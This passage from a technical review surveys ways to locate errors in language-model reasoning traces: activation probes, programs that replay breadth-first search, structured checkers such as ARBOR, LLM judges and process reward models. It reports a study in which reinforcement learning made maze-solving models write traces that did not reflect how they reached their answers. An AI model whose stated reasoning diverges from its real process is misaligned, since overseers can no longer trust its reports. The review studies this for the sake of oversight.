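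The linear probe did little better than guessing, whereas Yuan and colleagues report 0.95 for their probe. The models and training data differ, and so does the task. Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted whether a whole trace would fail, and the difficulty of the problem helps predict that. Difficulty is less helpful for finding the wrong step among the correct steps around it.

The classifier did not transfer well between tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K. When trained on GSM8K, it had 0.55 on arithmetic and 0.46 on Boolean expressions. The best transfer was from Boolean expressions to arithmetic, at 0.70, which was still below the best simple method. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, with 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K. Errors in different tasks therefore seem to leave different patterns, so a classifier for breadth-first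 search would probably need to be trained on errors from that task.

The graphs could sometimes point to the cause of an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and its graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When Zhao and colleagues switched that feature off, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Because these two examples were selected, they show that such a repair is possible but not how often it would work.

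### What "the model knows" could mean

None of these experiments shows that the model judges a step to be false and writes it anyway, as saying that it "knows" about an error would suggest. A probe learns from labelled examples which activations tend to accompany errors, and the model has no such labels while writing. The same caution applies to the probe that Karim and colleagues used in the filler-text experiments described earlier.

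The simpler explanations apply to different results. Problem difficulty can explain much of the success of probes that predict whether a whole trace will fail. Probes for planted errors can use the conflict between the planted text and what the model would have written. The addition probes seem to rely on partial information about the sum. The R1 feature is the best candidate for a signal that the model uses, since changing it changes whether the model stops to correct itself. However, the feature's error rates are unknown.

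A probe also cannot predict an error that comes from the random choice of the next token. A model's activations depend only on the text it has processed so far. If two attempts are identical up to the point where the model has listed B and E as neighbours of D, and only one goes on to add F, the activations before that choice are the same in both, so no probe could use them to predict which attempt would include F.

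A probe could still detect the omission after the model has finished the list. To rule out the simpler explanations, a test would have to compare complete and incomplete neighbour lists that the model wrote itself, of the same length and from the same graph. None of these studies ran such a test, so it remains unknown whether a reasoning model's activations contain information about an edge it has just left out.

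## Checking a trace by replaying the algorithm

The prompt of a graph problem includes any edge that the trace omits, so a program can detect the omission without the model's activations, which a probe needs. The program runs the search itself and compares each statement in the trace with the correct state of the search at that point. This comparison is simple once the trace is in a form that a program can read, but converting it is hard when a reasoning model has written it in ordinary prose.

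### A checker for breadth-first search

The checker builds adjacency lists from the edges in the prompt and keeps its own queue and visited set. When the trace reaches a node, the checker looks up that node's neighbours in the adjacency lists and updates the queue and visited set accordingly, regardless of what the model wrote. It checks each claim in the trace against these records and stops at the first mismatch.

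```
neighbours = adjacency lists built from the prompt
queue = [start]
visited = {start}

for each claim in the trace, in order:
    "now examine u":
        stop if u is not in the earliest level left in the queue
        remove u from the queue
        new = neighbours[u] without visited
        add new to the queue and to visited
    "u's neighbours are S":      stop if S differs from neighbours[u]
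    "the new nodes are N":       stop if N differs from new
    "the next level is empty":   stop if the queue is not empty
    "all nodes are covered":     stop if visited lacks a node
```

The first test allows any order within a level. On the eight-node search that forgets D-F, the checker runs as follows:

| Node | Neighbours in the trace | Neighbours in the prompt | Checker's queue afterwards | Result |
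|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C | B, C | match |
| B | A, C, D | A, C, D | C, D | match |
| C | A, B, E | A, B, E | D, E | match |
| D | B, E | B, E, F | E, F | F is missing |

The checker stops at D, long before the false statement that level 4 is empty, but only because the model wrote down D's neighbours. If the model had moved from D to E without listing them, the first failed claim would have been that level 4 is empty, when the checker's queue still held F. A stricter checker can treat moving to the next node as a claim that the previous node's list of neighbours is complete.

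The same approach works for the other procedures. For Kruskal's algorithm, the checker tracks the true connected components, so it catches the false statement that B and D are already connected. For a running total, it has to compare each weight with the edge list as well as check the addition, because the addition can be correct even when a weight was miscopied.

A program that can do all this has already solved the problem, so nobody needs to check the trace to get the answer. Checking is useful for finding where models go wrong and for labelling errors. Researchers can use the labelled errors to test detectors designed for problems without a known algorithm.

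### Why the checker stops at the first mismatch

Losing F also makes the model's statements about levels 3 and 4 false, so a checker that compared every claim with the true search would report three errors for one mistake. It could instead continue from the model's queue after the mismatch and look for a second, independent mistake, but it would then be checking a search of a different graph.

*REPOT* (2026), a method for repairing plans, defines this kind of replay formally. A plan is a list of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and each valid action changes the state from $s_{i-1}$ to $s_i$. If $a_k$ is the first invalid action, then

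$$\text{Replay}(s_0, a_1,\dots,a_n) = \big((a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}),\ s_{k-1},\ \epsilon_k\big)$$

The output is the longest valid prefix, the state at its end, and an error message. The model then continues from that state instead of starting again. In the D-F example, the valid prefix ends after C, with D and E in the queue.

A checker can place the first error too late, which *Verify to Amplify* (2026) calls a soundness mistake, or too early, which it calls a completeness mistake. Flagging only the empty level 4 would be too late. The pseudocode above can also flag an error too early. Suppose a model correctly finds H in level 4, then writes that level 5 is empty, skipping the step that examines H because H leads to no new nodes. The statement is true, but the checker rejects it because H is still in its queue.

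### From prose to claims

A checker can misread a trace because a reasoning model doesn't describe its steps in the checker's terms. "D connects to B and E" might list all of D's neighbors or only the first two. If the model later recaps what it found at D, a naive parser would read this as examining D again and report an error, because D has already left the queue. The model may also consider what would happen if an edge were absent, without claiming that it is.

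Corrections make checking harder. If a model writes that D's neighbours are B and E, and adds a sentence later that it missed F, the first statement was false but did no harm. A study of how often models make mistakes should count it, but someone looking for the cause of a wrong answer should not. To ignore corrected errors, the checker has to save its records at every step so that it can go back when the model withdraws a statement. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) describes an arithmetic parser that can't do this, and treats equations the model withdraws or only supposes like any others.

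Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini label errors directly in the prose, which avoided translation. This is simpler, but no program tracks the graph, and the labels can be wrong, as in the Sydney trace.

Another option is to have a language model translate the trace into a form that a program can check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each step as an assumption, a computation, a deduction or a conclusion, with references to the facts and earlier steps it depends on. A program then checks the references and repeats the calculations, and a language model judges whatever the program can't check.

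The translator can introduce its own errors, because a model that has read a faulty trace may leave out the rule that the trace breaks. Zhong and colleagues therefore had a model extract the facts and rules from the question before the translator saw any of the reasoning. With a graph, a translator might read in the trace that D's only neighbours are B and E, and then omit the edge D-F from its copy of the edge list. A program that reads the edges directly from the prompt can avoid this.

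How much a program can check depends on the subject. These are the shares that Zhong and colleagues report for a Qwen3 reasoning model:

| Task | Computation steps checked by program | Constraints checked by program |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81% | 11% |
| Planning a robot's moves | 62–71% | 36–43% |
| Working out family relationships | 3% | 1% |

In a separate test on solutions to GSM8K word problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. When the reasoning model revised its work using VeryTrace's error reports, its success rate on the planning tasks rose from 60% to 89%, and the number of competition problems it solved rose from 25 to 27 out of 30. Replacing the program's checks with a language model's judgement lowered the success rate on the largest planning tasks from 82% to 77%.

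These traces were easier to translate than most because the model was prompted to write small numbered steps and to list the premises and any changed variables for each, a structure that long chains of thought lack.

### 24,000 replayed searches

Li and colleagues, whose finding about new and visited nodes came up earlier, avoided the translation problem by training models to write searches in a fixed notation. Each problem gives a starting inventory, such as one unit each of A, B and C, a goal, and rules for converting resources, such as turning A and B into D. Every possible inventory is a node, and applying a rule leads to another node. The model has to work out the edges from the rules, whereas the earlier graph problems listed them.

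In this notation, EXPAND takes a node from the frontier, NEW records a node the search has not reached before, and DUP records that a rule leads to a node already reached. With CLOSE, the model explicitly claims to have tried every rule at the current node, and the checker then looks for any it skipped. After the search, PLAN gives the sequence of rules that reaches the goal.

The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on breadth-first and depth-first searches of 20,000 problems. They saved each model after each of six passes through the data and had all 24 versions solve the same 1,000 new problems. The checker found a first error in 5,318 of the 24,000 responses. In the table, an opportunity is a point where the response was correct so far and the event in question should have come next.

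| Event that should have come next | Opportunities | First errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEW | 928,999 | 2,761 | 0.30% |
| DUP | 813,457 | 2,143 | 0.26% |
| EXPAND | 639,587 | 63 | 0.01% |
| PLAN | 18,900 | 218 | 1.15% |

NEW and DUP made up 57% of the opportunities for error but 92.22% of the first errors. The models treated a known node as new 1,941 times and a new node as known 1,661 times. They almost never chose a wrong node to examine next, although the checker accepted any legal order, which made this error easier to avoid.

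On average, a response contained about 73 of these NEW and DUP steps before it ended or went wrong, so an error rate of less than 0.3% per step was enough to cause errors in about one response in five.

The rates are averages over models at very different stages of training. After one pass through the data, the four models solved between 10% and 46% of the problems, and after five passes between 84% and 99%. The mix of errors may also be specific to this setting. Forgotten edges were the main error in R1's prose traces, but a model trained to go through the rules one by one and then write CLOSE has fewer chances to skip a rule.

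Of the 218 errors in the final plan, 213 came from plans that ran out of a resource partway through. These errors occurred even though the search before the plan had passed every check.

### Repairing one step

Because the checker identifies the exact step, Li and colleagues could test how much a single error matters. From the responses after the second pass, they took all 767 whose first error was a confusion between NEW and DUP. They cut each response just before the error and had the same model continue four times, either without help, with only the correct label (NEW or DUP), or with the whole step corrected. These are the shares of continuations with a valid search and plan:

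| Model size | Cases | No help | Correct label | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 495 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 billion | 98 | 28% | 63% | 66% |
| 8 billion | 88 | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| 14 billion | 86 | 32% | 73% | 70% |
| All | 767 | 16.5% | 44.5% | 45.4% |

The label alone, one bit of information, gave nearly all of the benefit. The models could work out where a rule leads, but they couldn't always tell whether they had already been there. The overall figure understates the effect on the larger models, because nearly two thirds of the cases come from the smallest model.

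Even with the wrong step corrected, the three larger models failed in about a third of the continuations. Each had made this kind of first error on fewer than one problem in ten, so these continuations probably come from unusually hard problems, where another error is likely to follow. This is further evidence against the simple compounding formula's assumption that errors are spread evenly across problems.

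The same study tried to repeat the experiment on questions in ordinary language, using 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Two open-weight models of 2026, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered each question four times. No program can replay such reasoning, so the study used GPT-6 Astra to find the errors in wrong answers and write a minimal correction for each. GPT-6 Astra marked 3,197 errors. A second OpenAI model checked 48 of them, confirmed 42 as real errors, and approved the corrections for 33 of the 42.

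To separate passing slips from lasting gaps in knowledge, the researchers turned each faulty step into a short question of its own and asked the original model four times. In 84% of cases the model answered correctly at least three times, so it could usually do the step that it had got wrong in the trace. The remaining errors were more persistent, and 389 of them were suitable for the repair test:

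| Model and benchmark | Cases | No help | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, GPQA-Diamond | 41 | 17.1% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 22 | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Humanity's Last Exam | 272 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 54 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| All | 389 | 6.2% | 11.1% |

The gains on GPQA-Diamond are large but uncertain, with a confidence interval of 6 to 44 percentage points for Qwen. Li and colleagues attribute the small gains on Humanity's Last Exam to the difficulty of the remaining steps, since the models normally answered only 25% and 35% of those questions correctly. The gains may also be small because GPT-6 Astra marked more than four errors per wrong answer on average, and correcting a later error leaves the earlier ones in the text. The replay experiment, by contrast, always corrected the first error.

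Correcting the slips that the models did not usually repeat helped almost as much, raising success from 5.8% to 9.4%. Evidently, a slip can ruin an answer even if the model would normally get that step right.

### Tracking the state of free-form reasoning

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied replay to free-form prose traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model must work out who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, it must combine four numbers to make 24, and in PlanBench, it must find a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks, that reaches a goal.

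ARBOR has three parts:

- A parser, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step with one of seven operations and extracts its content in a standard form. Among the operations are deriving a result, assuming something, verifying a result, rejecting an option and restating something already known.
- A program applies these operations one after another to build a tree of reasoning states. Each node stores what the model had established by that point, and assumptions open new branches.
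- Further programs, which the paper calls oracles, compare the tree with the true problem. They determine whether a derived fact follows, whether a correct solution is still reachable from a branch, and whether a final answer is correct.

The program handles recaps by labeling restatements separately, and the tree lets it return to an earlier branch when the model backtracks. In one ZebraLogic trace, step 90 contradicted an assumption the model had made at step 66. ARBOR marked step 90 as an unsupported deduction. A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace, missed this error and instead flagged step 112, where the reasoning model correctly withdrew the assumption.

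Li, Wang and colleagues compared the two methods more broadly by having four language researchers judge a sample of the flagged steps. For unsupported deductions, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Token probabilities | 11% | 11% |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that the judges confirmed as errors. To make precision comparable across methods, the researchers set the thresholds of the other two so that each flagged about as much text as ARBOR did. For the process reward model, this meant flagging the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps. ARBOR's oracles give it access to the correct solutions, an advantage the reward model lacked. The reward model was also built for mathematics, whereas two of the three tasks are logic puzzles and planning.

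The recall figures are much less informative, because the researchers measured recall against 44 confirmed errors, 35 of which came from the sample of steps that ARBOR had flagged. Errors that no method flagged could not be among the 44, so ARBOR may find far fewer than 80% of all the unsupported deductions in the traces.

The parser is the weak point. Its labels agreed with the reference labels on 89% to 95% of steps, ignoring differences that don't affect the tree. The facts it extracted matched the reference exactly on only 78% to 85% of the steps that contained facts. A common mistake was to confuse a restated fact with a new inference. The researchers used these same traces to develop the parser, so it may do worse on new ones.

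In all three tasks, Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of the derivations that its established results did not support. This is close to the rate for self-checks on graph problems. Most wrong answers depended on an unsupported derivation, while few correct answers did.

ARBOR requires a problem with a finite search space and checkable answers, and its parser must be retuned for each family of models. Breadth-first search would suit ARBOR well, because the oracle would need only the edge list and the queue, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not test it on graph algorithms.

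### Wrong answers without a false equation

When there is no algorithm to replay, a program can still check whether the equations in a trace are true. Hegde tried this on GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023, and found a false equation in only 32.9% of the failures.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get 82. All four calculations are correct, but the model should not have multiplied by 3.

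Hegde combined the equation check with other signals, such as whether the trace used all the numbers in the question. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.74, but it flagged only 12% of the traces in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18% of the traces with right answers.

The 32.9% figure comes from a weak model on short word problems, where the main difficulty is choosing the right calculations. Execution slips are much more common in long search or spanning-tree problems, but many of them, such as a miscopied weight or a forgotten edge, don't produce a false equation either. The replay checker finds them because it compares the trace with the problem and the intended procedure, rather than only looking for contradictions within the text.

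To look for wrong plans, Hegde turned the calculations into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's output with the model's answer to the new question. With a price of five dollars per egg, the program gave 205, but the model answered 450. When the program and the model agreed, the original answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 32% overall. Disagreement was weaker evidence, because it occurred for 84% of wrong traces and 46% of correct ones. If a model applies the same wrong plan to both questions, its new answer will match the program's output and the test will miss the error.

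The study also shows why finding an error may not improve the answers. Suppose a detector flags *N* answers, of which a share $\pi$ are wrong, and the model tries each of them again. If a retry repairs a wrong answer with probability *R* and ruins a right one with probability *D*, the number of right answers changes by

$$N\big(\pi R-(1-\pi)D\big)$$

This is positive only if $\pi > D/(R+D)$. In Hegde's test, retries corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and ruined 74.6% of the right ones, so at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for retrying to help. In fact 87.6% were wrong, and the model gained a net 8 right answers on 1,319 questions. With the same number of retries, even a perfect detector would have produced a gain of only about 66.

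A replay checker rarely flags a correct trace if it parses the trace correctly. It can also supply the correct step along with the valid prefix, so the model doesn't have to start over. These advantages probably explain much of the difference between Hegde's 12.3% and the 45.4% in the search experiment, although the models and tasks also differ.

### Valid traces and correct answers

Replay tests what a model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) examined this by training transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained the steps of an A\* search followed by the path. A\* finds a path by always examining the frontier node with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal.

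The checker keeps lists of frontier cells and examined cells. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the one just examined, or examines a cell that is not on the frontier. It reports only the first error, because one wrong operation can make many later ones invalid.

| Training | Test mazes | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
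| Mazes without loops | without loops | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Mazes that may have loops | may have loops | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | may have loops | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Mazes that may have loops, with traces from other mazes | may have loops | 89.1% | 0% |

A path counted as correct if it led to the goal, even if it was not the shortest. In the third row, reinforcement learning made the model much better at finding paths but made its traces less reliable. The model trained on mazes without loops also found more paths after reinforcement learning, but nearly all of those paths still had valid traces.

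The last row is the most surprising. The researchers trained this model on shuffled traces, pairing each maze with the search from a different one. The model learned to write searches that had nothing to do with the maze it was given, yet it found more correct paths than the model trained on the right traces, so it must have found them in some other way.

Conversely, in about 8% of all responses from the model trained on mazes without loops, the search was valid but the final path did not match it.

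Despite these results, a reasoning model's trace may still affect its answer. The maze models were small and wrote in a fixed format, and one was trained on shuffled data, where using the trace would not have helped it. In the running-sum tests described earlier, models clearly did better when they wrote out the steps. But a valid trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so a checker should also compare the model's final answer with the one it computes itself.

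## Finding the first error with judges and trained scorers

A replay checker works only when the reasoning follows a known algorithm, and most model reasoning doesn't. Researchers therefore also use a second model to check the trace, usually to find the first error. They either prompt an ordinary language model to judge the steps or train a model to score them.

### What counts as the first error

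For steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$, let $y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and 0 if it is right. The first error is at step

$$\min\{\,t : y_t = 1\,\}$$

and the correct output is "none" if every step is right. In the search that forgets D-F, the model examines A, B, C, D, E and G, so the first error is at step 4.

The definition leaves out later steps because their labels would be ambiguous. When the model writes that level 3 is {G}, the statement doesn't match the graph but follows from D's incomplete list, so one reader could mark it wrong and another right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar algebra example, in which a solution finds *x* = 2 instead of 3 and then applies valid rules to the wrong value.

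Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the ambiguity by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so once one prefix is wrong, every longer one is too. The six prefixes of the D-F search have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and finding the first error means finding the first 1.

### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K and the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the location. They discarded about 30%, so the remaining errors are probably clearer than average.

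The annotations also show that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps. Errors appeared in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

The benchmark's score combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of faulty traces in which the checker names exactly the right step, and *c* the share of faultless traces that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

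$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge GSM8K solutions, found the first wrong step in 44.4% of the faulty ones but accepted only 6.2% of the faultless ones. The ordinary average of these figures is 25.3, but the harmonic mean is 10.9. A judge that flagged every solution would have a harmonic mean of zero, however well it located the errors, because it would accept no faultless solutions, and so would a judge that accepted every solution.

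Other measures can give a high score to a judge that flags every trace. In *BIG-Bench Mistake*, an older benchmark described below, 85% of the traces end in a wrong answer. A judge that calls every trace wrong has an F1 of 0.92 on the wrong traces and 0 on the right ones. The average, weighted by the number of traces of each kind, is 0.78.

The ProcessBench score counts naming the step after the error as a miss. It also gives equal weight to traces with and without errors, so it doesn't show how many flagged errors would be false alarms where errors are rare.

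### Language models as judges

*Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes an early test of judges on the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. Google's PaLM 2 generated the traces, and the errors were simple enough that human labellers agreed almost perfectly. The researchers prompted GPT models to name the faulty step after reading the whole trace, to give a verdict on each step, or to reason in writing before each verdict. The best model was right only 52.9% of the time.

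The model corrected errors more easily when it was told where they were. The researchers generated eight alternatives to the faulty step, chose one that differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. This fixed more answers than it spoiled. Replacing a randomly chosen step also produced gains, but fewer, and it spoiled more answers.

Judges improved considerably within a year. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 across the four collections, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. The best open-weight judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, averaged 71.5 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight verdicts. With a single verdict, generated by always choosing the most likely token, it averaged about 49. The vote may not explain the whole difference, because reasoning models can do worse without random sampling, as R1 did on the eight-disk puzzles.

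A model can be much worse at judging its own reasoning than another model's. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B succeeded in 44.1% of cases when it evaluated another model's flawed reasoning, but in only 17.3% when it evaluated its own. The comparison is imperfect because the model's own errors come from puzzles it had failed to solve, which may also be harder for it to judge.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their own errors better when they generate reasoning as a series of separate thoughts instead of continuous text. The benefit was greatest for larger models. In a graph search, writing a separate thought for each node examined would give the judge clear units to check.

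### Scorers trained on human labels

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small network in place of its normal output layer. At the end of each step, this network converts the model's activations into $q_t$, the estimated probability that the step is right. The simplest way to locate an error is to return the first step whose score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5. The scores also give a probability for each possible location:

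$$P(\text{first error at } j)=(1-q_j)\prod_{t<j}q_t$$

If the scorer gives the steps at A, B and C 0.95 each and the step at D 0.4, the probability that the first error is at D is 0.95³ × 0.6, or about 51%. Unlike a judge that writes a critique, the scorer needs only one pass through the trace, but it doesn't explain its scores.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) established this approach with PRM800K, a large set of mathematical solutions in which people rated each step as good, neutral or bad. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) note that annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, and estimate that up to a quarter of the labels could therefore be wrong.

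Even so, human labels helped. Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, and it averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 42.1 for the best of five existing open scorers. The new scorer's main weakness was accepting too many solutions. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 86% of the faultless solutions but located only 30% of the errors.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested which kinds of error scorers miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o add a particular kind of flaw to each, producing most of their 6,216 problems. The score combines performance on right and wrong steps. People scored 83.8 overall, and the best model, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. Here are three of the nine categories for the strongest trained scorer:

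| Flaw | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
|---|---|---|
| False statement made with great confidence | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition or premise | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Redundant step | 50.4 | 80.2 |

The scorer came within eight points of people on confident false statements but was 21 points behind them on missing conditions. This fits the earlier evidence that omissions are harder for language models to detect than false additions, and suggests that an omitted edge would be harder for such a scorer to detect than an invented one. However, the flaws were planted, and a hand check of a tenth of the problems found that up to 8% of the changes were faulty.

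### Scorers trained without human step labels

Human labels are expensive, so many scorers learn from automatically generated labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels each step by how often new continuations from that step reach the right answer. Two methods from 2026 avoid step labels.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor correct answers. They insert a plus sign after each supposedly right step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. The score for an error at step *j* is

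$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

For the D-F search, the correct marking has plus signs after A, B and C and a minus sign after D. Gadetsky and colleagues scored many traces together, so that earlier marked traces served as examples for later ones. The joint score could become misleadingly high when every trace had its error marked at the same position, so they added a correction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a scorer to choose error locations with high joint scores.

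Training raised F1 from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with using the same model's probabilities on one trace at a time. The average over all four collections rose from about 37 to 48. But this baseline had to judge each step without writing anything. When Zheng and colleagues let the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B, write critiques and vote eight times, it averaged 52.2. The trained scorer therefore takes much less compute to run than that judge but is slightly less accurate.

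Jia and colleagues use only the correctness of the final answer. Their scorer estimates the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and training compares a weighted average of these estimates with the outcome:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The weighted average of the $p_t$ makes every prefix contribute to the score. The researchers also tried taking the highest $p_t$, since a single bad step can invalidate a chain, but the scorer then learned to judge only the complete trace, because the last prefix contains everything needed to predict the outcome.

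The setting $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight goes to the prefixes with the highest error probabilities. If five prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.84 with $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.54 with $\alpha=1$. The main experiments used $\alpha=1$, at which no prefix can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The method as tested was therefore closer to taking a plain average (0.40 in this example) than to taking the highest probability (0.90).

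This scorer averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method trained on the same data. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using one of the four ProcessBench collections, which gave their method a small advantage.

The main difficulty may be that final answers are unreliable labels. In another test, the researchers labelled each trace by whether people had found any wrong step in it. With $\alpha=0.2$, a scorer trained on these labels came close to one trained on every step label. Final answers can miss wrong steps. For example, a search that omits C-E still gives the right distance to H, so training on final answers would treat the faulty trace as correct.

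The averages below show the range of results on ProcessBench. They aren't a controlled comparison, because the models and amounts of data differ.

| Source of training labels | Scorer | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 31.5 |
| Final answers | Jia and colleagues, 7 billion | 40.2 |
| None | Gadetsky and colleagues, 14 billion | 48 |
| People | Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion | 56.5 |
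| Continuations checked by a judge | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |

The last scorer was trained on a large unpublished dataset, so automatic labels filtered by a second model can work better than a smaller set of human labels.

Choosing among complete answers is a different task from locating errors. When Gadetsky and colleagues had scorers pick the best of eight answers, their own scorer reached 60.1% accuracy, and the supervised ones reached between 60.0% and 60.8%. The supervised scorers included Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which are far apart in the table. A scorer can therefore be useful for picking answers but poor at locating errors.

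### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli generate step labels with a program, which brings trained scorers closer to replay checking. Their problems come from automated planning, where each action changes the state of a small world, such as a stack of blocks. If the states are nodes and the actions are edges, planning is a search for a path. At each state, the program picks random actions, rates each one with an exact planner, and writes each action as a sentence.

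| Kind of action | Reward | Equivalent in a path search |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 0 | using an edge that doesn't exist |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | entering a dead end with no way back |
| Requires returning to an earlier state | 0.5 | having to retrace an edge |
| Valid but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 | taking a detour |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 | following a shortest path |

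The resulting dataset has about a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains. Further training on it raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 from 44.0 to 92.1 on planning traces from the training domains. On Rooms, a domain held out of training, F1 rose from 17.3 to 90.3. The model's ProcessBench average barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6. The planning data helped more when the original labels were poor. Adding it to Math-Shepherd's data raised the ProcessBench average from 30.4 to 44.0.

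The low starting scores show how poorly scorers trained on mathematics can transfer to state tracking. The scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K accepted every error-free planning trace but located fewer than 1% of the errors. Poor transfer may also have contributed to the process reward model's weak results in the ARBOR comparison.

The high scores after training apply to sentences built from the same kind of template as the training data, and these sentences are much more regular than a reasoning model's prose. The labels also cover only the actions in a trace. A plan never has to state that D's only neighbours are B and E, so the dataset has no equivalent of a forgotten edge or a false claim of completeness. A replay checker could produce labels for these errors in breadth-first search, because a program can remove a chosen edge from a correct trace and recompute the rest.

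### Where an error arises and where it shows

A judge that reads a trace from the beginning may miss the first error and flag only one of its consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of an error from the point where it becomes visible.

In the D-F search, a judge that looks up D's edges correctly will reject the incomplete list. But a language model reading the same shuffled edge list may overlook D-F just as the first model did. If so, the steps at E and G look correct, and the first visible sign of trouble is that level 4 is empty when the levels contain only six of the eight nodes in the edge list. A judge that flags the empty level has noticed a real problem, but the first error is the incomplete list at D.

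Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses prompts and requires no training. It works as follows:

1. A language model checks whether the question and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. The earliest problem that remains is where the error shows.
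3. The model reads the whole trace and proposes up to five possible sources, with the visible problem kept as one of the candidates.
4. It rewrites each candidate step and tests whether the new version fits the steps around it. It then chooses a source, taking these results into account.

Checking the next step would not expose the omission at D, because moving on to E is legitimate whether or not F is in the queue. PRO would have to find the error at D in the third stage, after the empty level had indicated a problem. Rewriting the step at D would then help, because it would give the model a specific lookup to repeat. The method should apply to a graph search in this way, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on one.

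On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO did little better than a method called GoV, which checks steps only in the forward direction. These F1 scores follow from the two accuracies that Wang and colleagues report:

| Judge | Whole trace at once | Forward checking (GoV) | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
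| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

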